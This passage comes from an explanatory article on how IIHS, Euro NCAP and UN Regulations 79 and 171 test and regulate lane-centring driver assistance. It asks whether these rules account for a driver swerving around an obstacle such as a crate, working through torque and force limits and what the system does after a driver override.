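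The difference between 3 and 6 points makes sense, because a driver who lets go after a swerve needs to know whether the car is steering. Other parts of the scale suit a missed obstacle less well. IIHS does not measure how hard the driver has to turn the wheel, so a system that stays on and resists the driver's steering can still earn a good rating. A design like Super Cruise's, which waits for the driver to re-centre the car, does not exactly fit any of the four descriptions, although it is the one that would not steer back towards the crate by itself.

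### Steering round a pothole for Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP measures the driver's steering effort. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives up to 25 points for "Driving Collaboration", which covers how the car responds when the driver steers without indicating, "for example to avoid an obstacle within the lane of travel".

In the pothole test, the car drives at 72 km/h in a lane 3.5 m wide with lane centring on. The tester turns the steering wheel one way and then the other in a smooth wave lasting 4 seconds, just far enough to bring the car within about 15 cm of the lane's edge. A second test, the partial lane change, takes the car about 50 cm over the line. The tester records the highest torque during the first half of each wave, averages it over three runs and repeats the procedure with lane centring off.

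Up to 5 of the points depend on that torque. A car gets all 5 if the driver needs no more than 2.5 Nm in either test. Above that, the score depends on how much lane centring adds to the ordinary steering effort, and a car gets none of the 5 points if lane centring doubles that effort.

The other 20 points require a torque below 5 Nm and three kinds of behaviour:

- Lane centring keeps helping throughout the pothole manoeuvre.
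- It may pause during a partial lane change, but must resume by itself once the car is back in its original lane.
- It must pause during a full lane change and resume by itself in the new lane.

The result also affects the star rating that most buyers see. A car that offers assisted driving must score at least half the points for Driving Collaboration, and half for driver monitoring, before it can earn any driver-monitoring points in its star rating. The torque measurement is worth only 5 of the 25 Driving Collaboration points, so a car needs some of the other 20 to reach half, and the protocol does not mention partial credit for them. A system that switches off as soon as the driver steers would presumably score less than half.

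Euro NCAP also grades assisted driving, separately from its star ratings. It scores how much the car helps and how well it keeps the driver engaged, each out of 100, and counts the lower score. If a car got no points for Driving Collaboration, which is part of the engagement score, that lower score could be no more than 75, however well the car steered.

### A motor that would pass

The pothole test is much gentler than the 3 m swerve around a crate, where sideways acceleration peaks at 2.1 m/s². A car 1.8 m wide moves about 0.7 m sideways in the pothole test and 1.35 m in the partial lane change. If each of these two movements follows a smooth wave lasting 4 seconds, sideways acceleration peaks at roughly 0.3 m/s² in the pothole test and 0.5 m/s² in the partial lane change.

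In that swerve, the illustrative lane centring made the driver apply up to 6 Nm. By the same calculation, the driver would need only about 1 Nm in the pothole test and about 2 Nm in the partial lane change. Both are under 2.5 Nm, so the motor would earn all 5 torque points even though it roughly triples the steering effort. The tester also stops recording halfway, before the pull is strongest.

Real motors do not behave like simple springs, and many have a torque limit that would help the driver in the larger swerve. But the test cannot distinguish a motor that gives way in an emergency from one that feels light only during small corrections. Adding a 3 m swerve, or recording the torque until the end of the wave, would show the difference.

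### Fifty newtons

Euro NCAP and IIHS can only reward or embarrass manufacturers through their ratings, but countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations also require cars to meet legal limits before they go on sale. The United States does not use those regulations, and Mueller and colleagues describe Level 2 systems there as "unregulated technology".

Under UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment including lane centring, the driver must be able to override the assistance at any time by a deliberate action. The regulation's introduction gives the example of avoiding an unexpected object in the road. The force needed to override lane centring may not exceed 50 newtons.

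*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a newer regulation from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 2 systems. It entered into force in September 2024 and keeps the 50 N limit. On the steering wheel assumed earlier, 50 N is about 9.3 Nm, nearly twice Euro NCAP's 5 Nm limit. The 6 Nm pull beside the crate (32 N at the rim) would be within the UN limit, but the 130 N pull with an integral term would exceed it.

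The UNECE regulation allows the system to stay active while the driver overrides it, provided that the driver's input has priority. The system may also let the driver make small corrections, such as steering round a pothole. The regulation does not require the system to stay active, so it can be legal for a system to stay on, pause or switch off.

The rules on what happens next depend on which control the driver used:

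| Driver's action | Effect on the system | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Braking harder than the system | Overrides speed control | Speed control must not resume without a separate action by the driver |
| Accelerating harder than the system | Overrides speed control | Speed control resumes |
| Steering | Overrides steering assistance | The override rule sets no condition |

That last cell matters most for a missed obstacle, because a system could legally begin steering back as soon as the driver relaxed, even with the crate still beside the car.

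More general requirements might rule out the worst designs. The manufacturer must ensure that the driver can control whatever the system does, including when it switches off, and must allow for the driver's reaction time. If a motor pulling at the full 50 N cut out while the car was beside the crate, the wheel would jump by about 11 degrees, according to the earlier calculation for a sudden release. That is enough for a sideways acceleration of about 3 m/s². An approval authority could reasonably reject such a design, but the regulation doesn't specify how large a jump is acceptable.

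The system must also keep the car from crossing a lane marking unintentionally while letting the driver cross deliberately. The regulation does not specify how the software should tell the two apart.

### Limits that the car cannot detect

Regulation 171's rules on system boundaries are more relevant to the crate problem. These boundaries are the conditions outside which the assistance may not work properly. If the system detects that it has passed a boundary, it must notify the driver and stop assisting in a controllable way. If the system cannot detect a declared boundary, the manufacturer must document this and justify to the approval authority why it does not make the system unsafe.

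A maker whose software does not recognise loose crates could argue that the driver is watching. UNECE rules also assume that the driver is watching, and they require the car to check. Above 10 km/h, the car must warn drivers who have looked away for 5 seconds. It must also tell drivers who take their hands off the wheel to put them back after 5 seconds, or up to 10 if it can confirm that they are watching the road.

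Such warnings would not have helped the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle until they hit it. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged. It also warns that drivers are more likely to trust a better driver-assistance system and supervise it less.

The approval tests include stationary vehicles and a cut-out. In the cut-out, the test car travels at 70 km/h behind a lead car at 50 km/h, which leaves the lane 3 seconds before reaching a stopped vehicle. The tests check the response the manufacturer has declared, so a manufacturer can declare a limited one. The driver may not make any steering corrections during these tests, which makes sense for measuring what the car can do alone. The authority assesses driver overrides separately, in scenarios it and the manufacturer agree on.

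Amendments are moving towards more automation and less contact with the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a second series of amendments that went to the June 2026 session of the UN's vehicle-regulation forum. They cover manoeuvres that the system starts by itself outside motorways and while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Another proposal would allow cars to omit prompts to hold the wheel at speeds up to 130 km/h on some motorway-like roads. A proposed supplement to the original regulation would change dozens of paragraphs, but not the one on steering override.

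### What a missed obstacle would need

| | Sideways movement | Peak sideways acceleration | Limit on the driver's effort | When the car may steer again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IIHS test | Up to 0.9 m in a 3.6 m lane | At most 0.75 m/s² | None | At once, for the best rating |
| Euro NCAP pothole | 0.7 m | 0.3 m/s² | 5 Nm for the main 20 points | It never stops |
| Euro NCAP partial lane change | 1.35 m | 0.5 m/s² | The same | Once back in the original lane |
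| Regulation 171 | Any | Any | 50 N, about 9.3 Nm | Not specified |
| Swerve round the crate | 3 m | 2.1 m/s² | Low enough not to delay the driver | After passing the crate, or in the new lane |

Designs that cope with potholes score better in the tests, and a driver who has learned that the wheel gives way to small corrections may push it with less hesitation in an emergency. But none of the tests includes a swerve close to the speed or size needed to avoid a crate when driving at 90 km/h.

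Euro NCAP's rule for a full lane change deals best with the return after a swerve. Where lanes are 3.5 m wide, a car that has moved 3 m sideways is wholly inside the next lane, so a system that met the rule would pause during the swerve and then centre the car in that lane. This would move the car half a metre further from the crate, even if the software had not detected it.

Drivers may not move that far. A car 1.8 m wide clears a 1 m wide crate in the middle of the lane after moving only 1.4 m. This leaves the car straddling the line, about where Euro NCAP's partial lane change ends. The protocol accepts a system that automatically returns the car to its original lane from there, and does not require the system to wait. This is convenient on an empty test track, but with a crate in the lane, the system would steer the car into it if the driver relaxed too early.
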